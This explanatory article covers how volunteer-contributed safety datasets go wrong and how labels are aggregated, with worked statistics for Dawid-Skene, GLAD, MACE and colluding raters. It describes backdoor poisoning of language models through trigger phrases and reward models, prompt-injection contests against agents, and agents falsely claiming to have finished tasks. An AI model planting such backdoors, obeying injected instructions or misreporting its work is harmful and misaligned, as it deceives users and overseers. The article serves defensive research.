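# Vetting volunteer-contributed data for AI safety evaluations against error and deliberate poisoning

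## What volunteers contribute to safety datasets, and how it can go wrong

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves acceptably, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime or whether a software agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Most of these tests use a dataset, a collection of questions, prompts, conversations or labels (each called an item), which the research team usually produces. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on the safety of language models and found that about half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. A much smaller share came from crowdworkers or competition entrants. But projects open to volunteers can collect material that a research team struggles to write itself, such as attacks devised by hundreds of strangers or judgements from people of many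 backgrounds.

A contributor is anyone outside the project team who supplies data or code, paid or not. A volunteer is an unpaid contributor.

### Four kinds of contribution, two uses

Contributors can write the test items. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code files, trying to make an AI agent do something harmful without telling its user. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then sampled up to nine successes for each pairing of model and task to build a test of 2,679 attacks. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an exercise, run with the US standards institute NIST, that was open to any adult living in the United States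 and enrolled 457 people.

Contributors can also label or rank existing items. In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, giving 43,050 ratings in total. Volunteers for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant, wrote answers to prompts and ranked competing answers to the same prompt.

Votes between models are a simpler kind of judgement. On the website Arena, visitors type a request, compare the results from different models and pick the better one. The company counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that Arena has added alignment measures to its rankings, such as whether a model takes actions nobody asked for or falsely claims to have finished a task. For its ranking of agents, Arena also counts the praise, complaints and corrections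 that users type while working, so some people contribute without voting.

Finally, volunteers contribute evaluation code, which feeds items to a model and scores the replies. *Announcing Inspect Evals*, written by Allaire on behalf of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, introduced a repository of dozens of community-contributed evaluations. Code carries a risk that a mislabelled question doesn't, because it runs on other people's computers. An automated review of new entries in the Inspect Evals register therefore checks for code that mines cryptocurrency or steals credentials, as well as for ordinary mistakes.

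This material is used either to test models or to train them. Researchers use a test set, such as the 2,679 contest attacks, only to score a model. Training data, such as OpenAssistant's conversations, is what a model learns from. Röttger and colleagues found that developers intended 112 of the 144 datasets for evaluation, while only six consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training. The same contributions can serve both purposes. Arena, for instance, uses community votes in a product that selects which model should answer each request.

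### Five faults

Random error is the most innocent fault. The contributor understands the task and wants to get it right but makes a mistake, perhaps because they are tired or misread a sentence. People make these mistakes independently, so a few more opinions on the same item will usually expose them.

Collecting more opinions helps much less when many contributors share a bias. These people are just as sincere, and either don't know that their judgement leans one way or would deny it. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored the harmfulness of a set of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. Women's ratings averaged 1.08 and men's 0.85; Black raters' averaged 1.2 and white raters' 0.77. A project that recruits mainly from one group will converge on that group's average, however many raters it adds. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) likewise found that demographics affected how paid workers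 labelled harmful posts about US elections. Outsiders often can't check for this bias. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, gave no information on who the annotators were.

Raters can share a bias that has nothing to do with their values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that some DICES raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. People who misread an instruction in the same way will agree with one another, and their agreement looks like evidence that their labels are correct.

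Spammers don't know the right answer and don't try to find it. They want a reward (money, points or a place on a scoreboard) for as little work as possible, so they may click at random, give the same answer every time or copy text from elsewhere. Organisers can catch the crudest spam automatically. Dziemian and colleagues deleted exact duplicates from their contest data, and *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes an app that collects adversarial questions from African experts and warns them when a question closely resembles one already in the dataset. Spammers who always pick the easiest label cause more trouble, because several of them can outvote a careful contributor.

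In coordinated manipulation, contributors submit whatever moves the total toward a specific result they want, such as a higher ranking for a particular model or a certain kind of content counting as safe. This normally takes many contributors, or the appearance of many. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent contributors, typically by opening many accounts. A rule that requires three people to agree fails if one person controls all three accounts.

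Backdoor insertion takes the most patience of the five. It is a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering data to make a model or a measurement go wrong. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be an odd phrase, but *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists whole sentences and writing styles. Only the attacker knows the trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who has no access to the model and can only add a limited number of examples to its training data, which is roughly the position of an ordinary contributor.

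Such an attacker wants the model to misbehave reliably on triggered inputs and behave normally on all others, so that nobody looks for the backdoor. Researchers measure how reliably it misbehaves with the attack success rate, which *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models for testing defences, covers several attacker aims, including switching off a model's refusals and making it classify unsafe content as safe.

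Several fields have each studied only part of this problem. Citizen science projects, in which volunteers record wildlife or classify astronomical images, have long practical experience of checking the work of honest amateurs. Statisticians have built models that use patterns of agreement to estimate how reliable each contributor is and which label is probably right. Computer security researchers who work on data poisoning study how much damage an intelligent opponent can do with a given amount of bad data.

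### Why a safety label is harder to check than a bird sighting

A clear photograph and a competent birdwatcher can usually settle whether a volunteer saw a heron, but many safety items have no comparable check. For example, some DICES raters thought a chatbot responded unsafely when it changed the subject after an offensive remark, while the experts who wrote the reference labels thought the reply was fine. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the policy didn't cover the case. They also had five language models label the same set of chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items. They expect human annotators to differ more.

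They trace disagreement to misread tasks, vague policies and differing values, and each calls for its own remedy: better instructions, a rewritten policy, or a decision about whose values count. A majority vote treats them all alike. Yet *Web(er) of Hate* found 48 datasets that settled disagreements by simple majority, and nine that threw the disputed items away. (A single label is perfectly reasonable where the organisers have written a rule and only want to know whether an item breaks it. The trouble comes when they want to know what people consider harmful.)

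Unsafe cases are also rare in ordinary use. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. A contributor who marked every session "safe" on that count, without reading any, would be right about 98% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a spammer from a careful reader, and organisers who mix in gold items, whose right answers they already know, need plenty of unsafe ones. Even among contest entrants trying hard to cause failures, only about 3% of attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' data succeeded. Organisers can select for harmful material, as in the election dataset of *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, where about 60% of posts carry at least one harmful-content label.

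*SURE* (2026) describes building safety datasets as sometimes distressing and exhausting for crowdworkers, and used a language model to generate part of its data to reduce what people had to see. When the content is hazardous, fewer people can check it afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of their successful attacks, chosen because they worked on an openly available model and on no closed one, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. That seems a sensible precaution, but most outsiders can't check the unpublished attacks for errors.

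The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A wrong "unsafe" label may teach a model to refuse a harmless request, or lower the score of a model that did nothing wrong. A wrong "safe" label may let a dangerous model pass, or teach a model that the dangerous answer is acceptable. Suppose a wrong "safe" label does $c$ times as much harm as a wrong "unsafe" one, and the chance that an item is unsafe is $p$. Labeling it safe has an expected harm of $pc$, and labeling it unsafe has an expected harm of $1-p$, so "unsafe" is the better label whenever $p > 1/(1+c)$. With $c = 9$, the threshold is 10%. A simple majority vote ignores this difference in harm, and test designers rarely record the information they would need to set $c$. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between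 levels of severity.

### What ten bad items can do to a test score

For a test set, there is at least a firm limit on the damage. Suppose it has $n$ items, a model gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 on each, and the result is the average:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Someone could replace $k$ of the $n$ items with bad ones, or corrupt their entries in the answer key (the answers the test counts as correct). Each change can alter that item's score $s_i$ by at most 1 and doesn't affect the other scores, so the average moves by at most $k/n$. Ten bad items in 500 can shift it by at most 2 percentage points, whether they come from carelessness or a skilled attacker. This limit applies to much of current practice, since Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or solely on pass/fail proportions.

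A shift of two points can still matter. The bad items might raise one model's score and lower another's, so the gap between two models can move by up to $2k/n$, or 4 points in the example. If the 500 items fall into ten categories of 50 and all the bad ones are in the same category, the score for that category can move by 20 points. If a model truly fails on 2% of the items, or ten of them, ten well-placed bad items could hide every failure. The limit also assumes that the scoring code is sound, because a fault in the code can affect all 500 items.

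### How contributed data becomes model behaviour

Training data has no such proportional limit, because of how models learn. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of prompts with example answers. For each prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that answer a little more probable. The goal is to reduce the sum of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over all the examples. The model therefore learns to imitate the answers that contributors write.

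Preference training uses choices instead. Contributors see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and these choices are called preference data. A common method is to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is close to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, omits the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Either way, a contributor can shape a model without writing any of its training text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a few poisoned examples can introduce a backdoor through the reward model. The examples teach the reward model to give distorted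 scores when a trigger phrase is present, and the language model learns the trigger's effect from those scores.

A bad test item changes one term in an average, whereas a bad training example changes weights that the model will use on every later input. Honest examples can't be relied on to counteract it. If the trigger is a phrase that no honest contributor would write, only the poisoned examples directly show the model how to respond to it. This is probably a large part of why the poisoned share of a dataset matters less than one would expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found, for example, that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of very different sizes.

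Projects that only build test sets can't ignore these problems either. Wu and colleagues point out that competition encourages developers to train on whatever raises their scores, including data released alongside a test and sometimes the test items themselves, reworded or not. Once a developer trains on the test items, the $k$ bad ones become $k$ poisoned training examples, and $k/n$ no longer caps the harm.

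## Theory: combining the judgements of honest but fallible volunteers

Asking several people about the same item is the standard protection against honest mistakes. Statisticians call combining their answers into a single label, rank or probability aggregation. Most projects that describe how they do this use majority voting. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of papers that introduced datasets, found that 34% of the labelling projects used majority voting and 46% gave no clear account of their method. Only two publications used the Dawid-Skene model, the statistical method on which most alternatives to majority voting build.

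### How far a majority vote goes

Suppose five volunteers each label an item "safe" or "unsafe", and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the chance of a correct majority is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942$$

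Three such volunteers would reach 89.6%, and nine would reach 98.0%. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved more generally that as the number of voters grows, the better option almost surely wins. *Aggregating Information by Voting* points out that the proof assumes everyone's opinion is equally reliable. Voters also have to be right more often than not. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single volunteer. This can easily happen with safety items, for example when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that sounds sensible to people without training.

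The calculation above also assumes that volunteers err independently, meaning that one person's mistake on an item doesn't make the next person's mistake more likely. Suppose everybody gets the same 10% of items wrong, and each volunteer is right 88.9% of the time on the rest. Each volunteer is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 89.0% of the time, and adding more volunteers can't raise that above 90%.

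Real data look more like this second case. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.6% for ten crowdworkers who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Ten independent people of that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 99.2% of the time (with ties settled by a coin toss), but the actual majority was right on only 89.3% of the items. The comparison is rough because the average counts every worker equally, however few items they labelled. Still, the majority of ten independent workers would be wrong that often only if each worker were right about 70% of the time. Some sentence pairs probably misled most people.

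### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote also ignores differences in accuracy between volunteers. Organisers who knew each person's error rates could work out the most probable answers, but they would need the right answers to measure those rates directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the answers and the error rates together, for patient records where nobody has the true answer.

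In their model every item has a true label that nobody sees. A number $\pi_k$ gives the share of items whose true label is $k$, called the prevalence of that label. Each contributor $j$ has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label for each true label. For a cautious volunteer it might look like this:

| True label | Volunteer answers "safe" | Volunteer answers "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
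| Safe | 70% | 30% |
| Unsafe | 5% | 95% |

This person rarely misses a dangerous item but raises many false alarms, a pattern that a single accuracy figure would hide. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes contributors behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent given the true label.

The estimation procedure is called expectation-maximisation, or EM. It runs as follows:

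1. Give every item a provisional probability for each label, usually the share of votes that the label received.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts, and use them to estimate the prevalences and confusion matrices (the maximisation step). If the items that a volunteer labelled add up to 20 expected unsafe items, and the ones she marked "unsafe" account for 15 of those 20, then her estimated rate of catching unsafe items is 75%.
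3. Recalculate each item's probabilities from the new estimates (the expectation step). Write $\theta^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ for the chance that contributor $j$ answers $\ell$ when the truth is $k$, and $\ell_{ij}$ for the answer that $j$ gave on item $i$. Then

$$P(\text{item } i \text{ is } k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k\,\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{m\,\ell_{ij}}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

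*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) notes that Dawid and Skene's method finds only a locally best answer, one that no small change would improve. Their abstract calls the method "slow but sure", but running it from several starting points and keeping the best result is a sensible precaution.

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without an answer key. The information comes from how often people agree. Take three volunteers: Asha, who is right 90% of the time on safe and unsafe items alike, and Ben and Carla, who are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, Asha agrees with Ben on 58% of items and with Carla on 58%, while Ben and Carla agree on 52%. Now define $a = 2p - 1$ for a volunteer with accuracy $p$, and let $c$ be the rate at which two people agree minus the rate at which they disagree. For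 any pair, $c$ equals the product of their two $a$ values, so

$$a_{\text{Asha}}^2 = \frac{c_{\text{Asha,Ben}} \times c_{\text{Asha,Carla}}}{c_{\text{Ben,Carla}}} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

This gives $a = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 90%, which is correct, and nobody has looked at a single right answer.

This calculation has two weaknesses, which the full model shares. The first is that the square root could equally be negative, so accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates with every label reversed. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids the reversed solution, because it amounts to assuming that most people are right more often than not.

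Dependence is the more serious weakness. Suppose Ben and Carla both misread the instructions in the same way, so that they always give the same answer and are still right only 60% of the time. Their $c$ rises to 1, and the formula now gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for Ben and Carla and 58% for Asha. People can also coordinate their answers on purpose, and dealing with that needs different mathematics.

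A full confusion matrix also needs a lot of data. With $L$ possible labels, it has $L(L-1)$ free numbers per contributor, which is 2 for safe/unsafe but 12 for a four-level severity scale. Twenty labelled items are too few to estimate 12 numbers reliably. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits accidental patterns as well as real ones. The simpler one-coin model gives each contributor a single accuracy, as in the example of Asha, Ben and Carla. Open projects may have to use this simpler model because they usually have many volunteers who each label only a few items.

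### When one vote should beat two

Suppose half of all items are unsafe. Asha has a 90% chance of labelling any item correctly, Ben and Carla each have a 60% chance, and their errors are independent. Asha marks an item "unsafe", and Ben and Carla mark it "safe", so a majority vote labels it safe. If the item is unsafe, the chance of getting these three answers is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If it is safe, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The probability that the item is unsafe is therefore $0.144/(0.144+0.036) = 0.8$, so it should be labelled unsafe despite the majority vote.

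If only 10% of items are unsafe, the same three answers give

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.144}{0.1 \times 0.144 + 0.9 \times 0.036} \approx 0.31$$

so the item is probably safe after all. It should still get the label "unsafe" if a wrong "safe" does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrong "unsafe". A majority vote discards the probability that this decision needs.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows for the Dawid-Skene model in general. In the one-coin version, a contributor with accuracy $p$ has the weight

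$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is their log-odds of being right. Add the weights of everyone who answered "unsafe", subtract the weights of everyone who answered "safe", and add the log-odds that an item is unsafe before anyone has voted. A positive total means "unsafe" is more probable. Asha's weight is 2.20, while Ben and Carla have 0.41 each, so it takes six Bens to outvote her. At a prevalence of 10% the starting log-odds are −2.20, which exactly cancels her vote.

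A contributor who guesses has an accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero, while one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite label. A contributor with an estimated accuracy of 100% gets an infinite weight and overrules everyone else, which is unjustified if the estimate rests on ten items. The usual remedy is to add a few imaginary results to everyone's record. With one extra success and one extra failure, a perfect score on ten items counts as 11 out of 12, or 92%.

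With a full confusion matrix, the weight depends on the answer as well as the person. When the cautious volunteer in the table says "unsafe", the odds that the item is unsafe rise only about threefold (0.95/0.30), but when she says "safe", they fall by a factor of 14 (0.70/0.05). Her "safe" answers are therefore much stronger evidence than her "unsafe" ones, which could make her useful to a project that wants to clear items as harmless.

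The weights can mislead when a contributor's skill varies by subject. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares two invented crowds. The first is mostly spammers with a few experts, and the Dawid-Skene method finds the experts, whereas under majority voting the spammers outvote them. The second contains people who are expert on only one type of item. The method gives them most of the weight on every item, so it gets the other type wrong and does worse than a simple majority vote. This seems a real danger for safety datasets, which often mix hate speech, self-harm, chemistry and computer security. Fitting the model separately for each subject would help, but leaves less data for each estimate.

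### Difficult items and careless clicks

Dawid and Skene treat all items with the same true label as equally hard. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that assumption. In their model, GLAD, each labeller has an ability $\alpha$ and each item an easiness $\beta$, which is always positive. The chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

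so the log-odds of being right are simply $\alpha\beta$. A person with $\alpha = 2$ is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta = 1$ but only 62% of the time on one with $\beta = 0.25$. EM again does the estimating, this time of labels, abilities and difficulties together. A labeller who has the scale upside down gets a negative $\alpha$, and the method reverses their answers, so their work isn't wasted.

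Easiness matters because a mistake on an obvious item is strong evidence of carelessness, while a mistake on a borderline one is weak evidence of anything. But the formula can't represent an item that fools people, because as $\beta$ approaches zero, the accuracy of anyone with positive ability falls towards 50% but never below it. Psychologists developed another family of models, called item response models, for exams. In the simplest, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, so weaker candidates do worse than chance on a hard enough question. This better describes how people judge dangerous advice that sounds sensible.

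Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were more concerned with paid workers who click without reading. MACE assumes that on each item a contributor is either trying or spamming. They try with probability $\theta$, and when they try they always give the correct label. Otherwise they pick a label out of personal habit, such as usually clicking "safe", regardless of the item. Suppose someone tries 60% of the time and, when spamming, clicks "safe" nine times in ten. They will mark a truly unsafe item "unsafe" 64% of the time ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1$), but a truly safe one only 4% of the time. Their "unsafe" labels are therefore much better evidence than their "safe" labels.

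MACE assumes that people who try are always right. This is plainly false, and Hovy and colleagues say they assume it to keep the model small. With four labels, MACE needs 4 numbers per contributor, while a full confusion matrix needs 12. MACE also starts by assuming that all labels are equally common, which is a poor fit where unsafe items are rare, given how much prevalence changed the verdict on Asha's vote.

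Their tests used three sets of language questions that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had answered and experts had checked. The estimated $\theta$ correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy on each set. For Cohen's kappa, a common measure of how much people agree beyond chance, the correlations were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The lowest figure came from a set where nearly everybody was right, so there was little disagreement to learn from.

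MACE can also leave out the items whose labels are least certain. In a version with built-in assumptions about how people behave, leaving out the least certain 25% raised accuracy on two of the sets, from 93% on one and 94% on the other to 98% on both. This may be the most useful feature of such models for a safety project, because the organisers can send those items to an expert.

### What gold items add

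Gold items fit into all these models in the same way. In the expectation step, the program keeps their known labels fixed, which Whitehill and colleagues call "clamping", and recalculates only the labels of the other items. The maximisation step then compares contributors' labels with the known labels on gold items and with the estimated labels on the rest.

This rules out the reversed solution, in which every label is backwards, because a crowd that is mostly right on gold items can't be mostly wrong overall. It can also expose a shared misreading. If Ben and Carla always agree but both fail 40% of the gold items, their agreement no longer looks like perfect accuracy. How far this corrects the other labels depends on the number of gold items, because the pair's misleading agreement on ordinary items still raises their estimated accuracy. The models must also assume that people treat gold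 items like any others.

Hovy and colleagues supplied the right answers for increasing shares of two of their datasets. MACE gained more from a given number of known answers than a majority vote did, and the difference was largest when few answers were known. A majority vote can use a known answer only for that one item, whereas MACE also uses it to revise its estimate of how reliable each person who labelled the item is.

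The number of gold items limits how precisely anyone can measure a single contributor's accuracy. If someone's true accuracy is 80%, their score on 20 gold items will usually fall between 62% and 98%. On 100 items the range is about 72% to 88%. If only 2% of 50 gold items are unsafe, only one tests whether the volunteer misses unsafe items. Space Warps, a project in which volunteers look for galaxies that bend the light of others behind them, solves a similar problem by planting many artificial examples of these rare galaxies.

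### Are the models better than counting votes?

Usually they are, by a modest amount. These are the accuracies that the inventors of GLAD and MACE reported:

| Test | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated easy and hard images, Whitehill and colleagues | 88.8% | 91.6% | 95.5% | – |
| Genuine and polite smiles, Whitehill and colleagues | 71.9% | – | 78.1% | – |
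| Does one sentence follow from another? Hovy and colleagues | 90% | – | – | 93% |
| Order of events in a text, Hovy and colleagues | 93% | – | – | 94% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word, Hovy and colleagues | 99% | – | – | 99% |

The simulation is the least informative of the five, since Whitehill and colleagues built into it the differences in difficulty that their model is designed to detect. The smile-labelling task is closer to a safety task because the kinds of smile are hard to tell apart even for trained experts. Twenty people labelled 160 photographs, and two trained experts supplied the answer key.

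Wullschleger and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026, testing majority voting, Dawid-Skene, GLAD, MACE and several item response models on six datasets with expert-checked answers. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of a label's true cases that the method finds with the share of its findings that are correct. An item response model came first on four of the six datasets, but by small margins. The clearest gain came on photographs of similar-looking animals, where twenty laypeople kept confusing the same species. Models with confusion matrices, including Dawid-Skene, did well there because they could learn which species each person confused.

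How much a model can improve on majority voting depends on how often the majority is already right. The majority was right 99.2% of the time on a set of everyday images with about 51 labels each, but 80.8% of the time on the look-alike animals, which had about five labels each. A model should therefore help most when a project has only a few labels per item and contributors of very mixed skill, provided that each contributor labels enough items to reveal their habits. However, none of the six datasets concerns AI safety, and all have answers that experts could settle.

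### When disagreement isn't error

All these models assume that each item has one true label and that anyone who departs from it has made a mistake. Many researchers reject this assumption for safety judgements. Their best evidence is the DICES ratings of chatbot conversations. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups in the United States for *DICES Dataset*, and kept 104 after checking the quality of their work.

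Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Sixty-one raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% said "unsafe", against 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in America explains the difference, and carelessness seems an unlikely explanation. They chose the example because it is striking, and with so few raters the true gap for this conversation could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 61 percentage points. But most projects use three to five raters per item, too few to reveal such a gap. Five people drawn at random from a crowd with the same overall split would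 return a majority for "unsafe" only about two times in three.

A model that assumes a single truth makes this worse. Suppose 70 raters share one standard and 30 share another, the two standards conflict on 20% of items, and everyone applies their own correctly 95% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method will tend to treat the larger group's standard as the truth. It will then estimate the larger group's accuracy at 95% and the smaller group's at 77%, giving individual weights of 2.94 and 1.21. The smaller group is 30% of the raters but has only 15% of the total weight. Wullschleger and colleagues similarly warn that their own ability scores could be biased against people who hold valid minority views.

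The same thing happens when organisers use such scores to expel people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three scoring methods on DICES, including MACE and Cohen's kappa. The test removed the lowest-scoring raters and checked whether they were among the 19 whom the organisers had rejected. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. Beyond that, they increasingly removed honest people who disagreed with the others, and the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters. Most of the rejected raters gave answers similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out were less random than honest raters, because they kept giving the same answer.

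That last result needs some caution. Giving the same answer to every conversation was one of the reasons Aroyo and colleagues rejected people, so the detectable spammers were partly bound to be repetitive. Fleisig and colleagues could find only one other suitable dataset, a survey of crowdworkers. Still, their advice to remove very few people based on their labels alone seems right for subjective tasks. They suggest adding other evidence, such as response times and test questions with unambiguous answers. Contested items make bad test questions because they test whether a volunteer shares the organisers' opinions.

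Researchers who accept the objection have two main replies. One is to keep the distribution of answers. The lynching conversation would then be labelled "59% unsafe", and dataset users could choose their own threshold. Keeping the distribution can help even when a question has one correct answer. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) trained image classifiers on labels from simulated workers. Using every individual label gave the lowest error, and Dawid-Skene and GLAD did better when they output probabilities instead of single labels.

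The other reply is to model groups explicitly. Homan and colleagues analysed ratings from 252 people on 1,340 conversations with a multilevel model, which explains each rating by adding effects for the conversation, the individual rater and the rater's demographic groups. With everything else held constant, they found no clear difference between most ethnic groups, or between men and women. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more. For instance, South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely than White men to call one unsafe. A project that reports results for women and for Asian raters separately would miss this. But dividing raters into combinations soon produces very small groups, as only ten of the raters were Indigenous even before dividing them by gender.

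With either approach, somebody still has to decide whose view should count, though statistics can show how that choice affects the result. The lynching conversation would be 53% unsafe if Black and White raters had equal weight, but 39% unsafe if White raters had nine times the weight of Black raters. Under a majority rule, the second weighting would change its label from unsafe to safe.

Treating all disagreement as legitimate would also be a mistake. Trust and safety experts labelled the DICES conversations too, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The public may be more relaxed than the experts, or it may have missed things. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters had misunderstood the task. Aroyo and colleagues themselves say that separating sincere differences from rater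 error and poor task design needs more work.

### Language models as judges

Many evaluations now use language models to grade the outputs of other models, often with several judges at once. Combining their verdicts is much the same problem as combining volunteers' judgements, and researchers have used the same methods. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid-Skene model to the yes/no verdicts of a panel of judges and uses the remaining uncertainty about each item to flag verdicts that may be wrong. A simple vote count can't flag errors by unanimous panels, because it gives their verdicts an uncertainty of zero whether they are right or wrong.

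Unanimity can mean less than it seems to. Imagine three judges that each recognise only 40% of unsafe replies but correctly pass 95% of safe ones, and suppose that half of the replies are unsafe. If all three say "safe", the chance that the reply is unsafe anyway is

$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.95^3} \approx 0.20$$

That holds only if the judges' errors are independent. If the judges always give the same verdict, the panel is no more accurate than one judge, and the chance rises to $0.6/(0.6+0.95)$, or 39%.

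Language models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's outputs, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the independence assumption and uses an Ising model, which has a separate term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their answers move together. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) also proposes a method that allows for dependence. But ten judges form 45 pairs, and estimating that many relationships takes a lot of data. The Ising paper criticizes an earlier method for a similar reason, and adds that differences in item difficulty can make judges look more closely related than they are. Without some items that people have checked independently, it's hard to know whether a panel of similar models agrees because the reply is safe or because they all missed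 the same thing.

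## Theory: what can be guaranteed when contributors collude

The Dawid-Skene model and related models infer accuracy from agreement, but contributors who coordinate can agree on wrong answers as often as they choose.

Suppose ten people label 500 items as safe or unsafe, and half the items are unsafe. Four people are honest and always right, while six collude and always give the wrong answer. The organisers see a group of six and a group of four that disagree on every item, which is also what they would see if the six were right and the four were wrong. The observed answers are equally probable under both explanations, so more data of the same kind won't show which one is correct. A program that starts from the majority vote will settle on the colluders' labels.

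*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* gives conditions for detecting colluders from contributors' answers. Honest contributors must do better than chance, and there must be more than $K^2$ of them, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. That means at least five honest contributors for safe/unsafe labels and at least 17 for a four-level severity scale. The colluders must also choose their answers without seeing the honest ones, which is doubtful when a project publishes votes while still collecting them.

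### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Colluders don't even need a majority if the organisers weight votes by past accuracy. Suppose two colluders answer the gold items carefully, so that the organisers rate them 95% accurate. Each gets a weight of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. An honest volunteer who is right 80% of the time gets $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. When the two colluders call a dangerous item "safe" and four honest volunteers call it "unsafe", the totals are

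$$2 \times 2.94 = 5.89 \quad \text{against} \quad 4 \times 1.39 = 5.55$$

and the colluders win. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the model gives "safe" a probability of 59%. A simple majority vote would have got this item right.

A successful lie also damages the honest volunteers' records more than the colluders'. When the program next updates its accuracy estimates, it credits each colluder with 0.59 of a correct answer on this item and each honest volunteer with 0.41.

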